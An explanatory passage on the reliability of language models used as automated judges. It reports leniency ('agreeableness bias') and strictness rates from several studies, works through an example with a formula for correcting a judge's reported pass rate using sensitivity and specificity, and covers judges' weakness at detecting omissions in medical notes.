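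Some language models judge more strictly than people. The judge in the managerial study gave lower scores than the managers did. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested a judge of legal answers, 10.8% of all the answers failed with the judge but were correct according to people, while only 0.9% passed with the judge but were incorrect according to people. For example, the judge might fail an answer that was consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

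### When most answers are valid

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured leniency on a larger scale. They used 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V2.5. Experts had labelled the feedback from six models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most of the 14 judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this tendency *agreeableness bias*. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, and only 2% of the invalid feedback was caught by all 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest of any judge.

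This bias is easy to miss when most answers are valid. Suppose a judge passes 96% of valid answers and catches 25% of invalid ones, and grades 1,000 answers from each of two models:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really valid | 925 | 700 |
| Valid answers the judge passes | 888 | 672 |
| Invalid answers the judge passes | 56 | 225 |
| Share the judge reports as valid | 94.4% | 89.7% |

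For Model X, the judge overestimates the share of valid answers by only about two points, although it misses three-quarters of the invalid ones. Its verdicts are right 90.7% of the time, but passing every answer would be right 92.5% of the time. For Model Y, the judge's estimate is almost 20 points too high. As a result, its scores put the two models less than five points apart, when the real difference is 22.5 points.

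Researchers can correct the estimate if they know the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses *sensitivity* for the share of correct answers that the judge passes and *specificity* for the share of incorrect answers that it catches. The share that the judge reports as valid is then

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

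Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Model X, this is (0.944 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) ≈ 0.92. Researchers can estimate unknown error rates from a sample labelled by people. But the correction is sensitive to small errors when the judge is weak. Here the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the reported share changes the corrected share by almost five points. The sample also needs enough invalid answers to estimate specificity well, and these are scarce when most answers are valid.

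Jain and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the error in estimates of how much of a model's feedback is valid. Counting feedback as invalid when at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it reduced the largest error to 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. A statistical correction based on expert labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points. Both methods improve these estimates much more than they improve verdicts on individual answers. The four-vote rule still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

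The judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and judging feedback on code differs from judging an analysis of data. The exact rates may not apply to current judges, but the calculation applies to any judge that passes valid answers more reliably than it catches faulty ones.

### Misreadings and omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives the clearest comparison between kinds of fault. It tested eight designs for judging computer-written notes of medical consultations. Each judge scored a faulty note and an otherwise identical note without the fault. The researchers measured how often the faulty note got the lower score, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, which includes misreadings, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt or having judges vote didn't make them usefully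 better at finding omissions.

None of these studies measured outright misreadings separately from partial ones. The evidence on illogical extrapolation is mixed. Afrasyab's judges accepted replies that a clinician considered overconfident, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected some inferences that people considered sound.

The judge found more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, like an annotator with a list of expected content. A physician on the research team reviewed ten notes on which this procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the procedure every time. The procedure still failed when the missing fact appeared in another form elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might leave an allergy out of the allergy list but mention it in passing in the patient's history.
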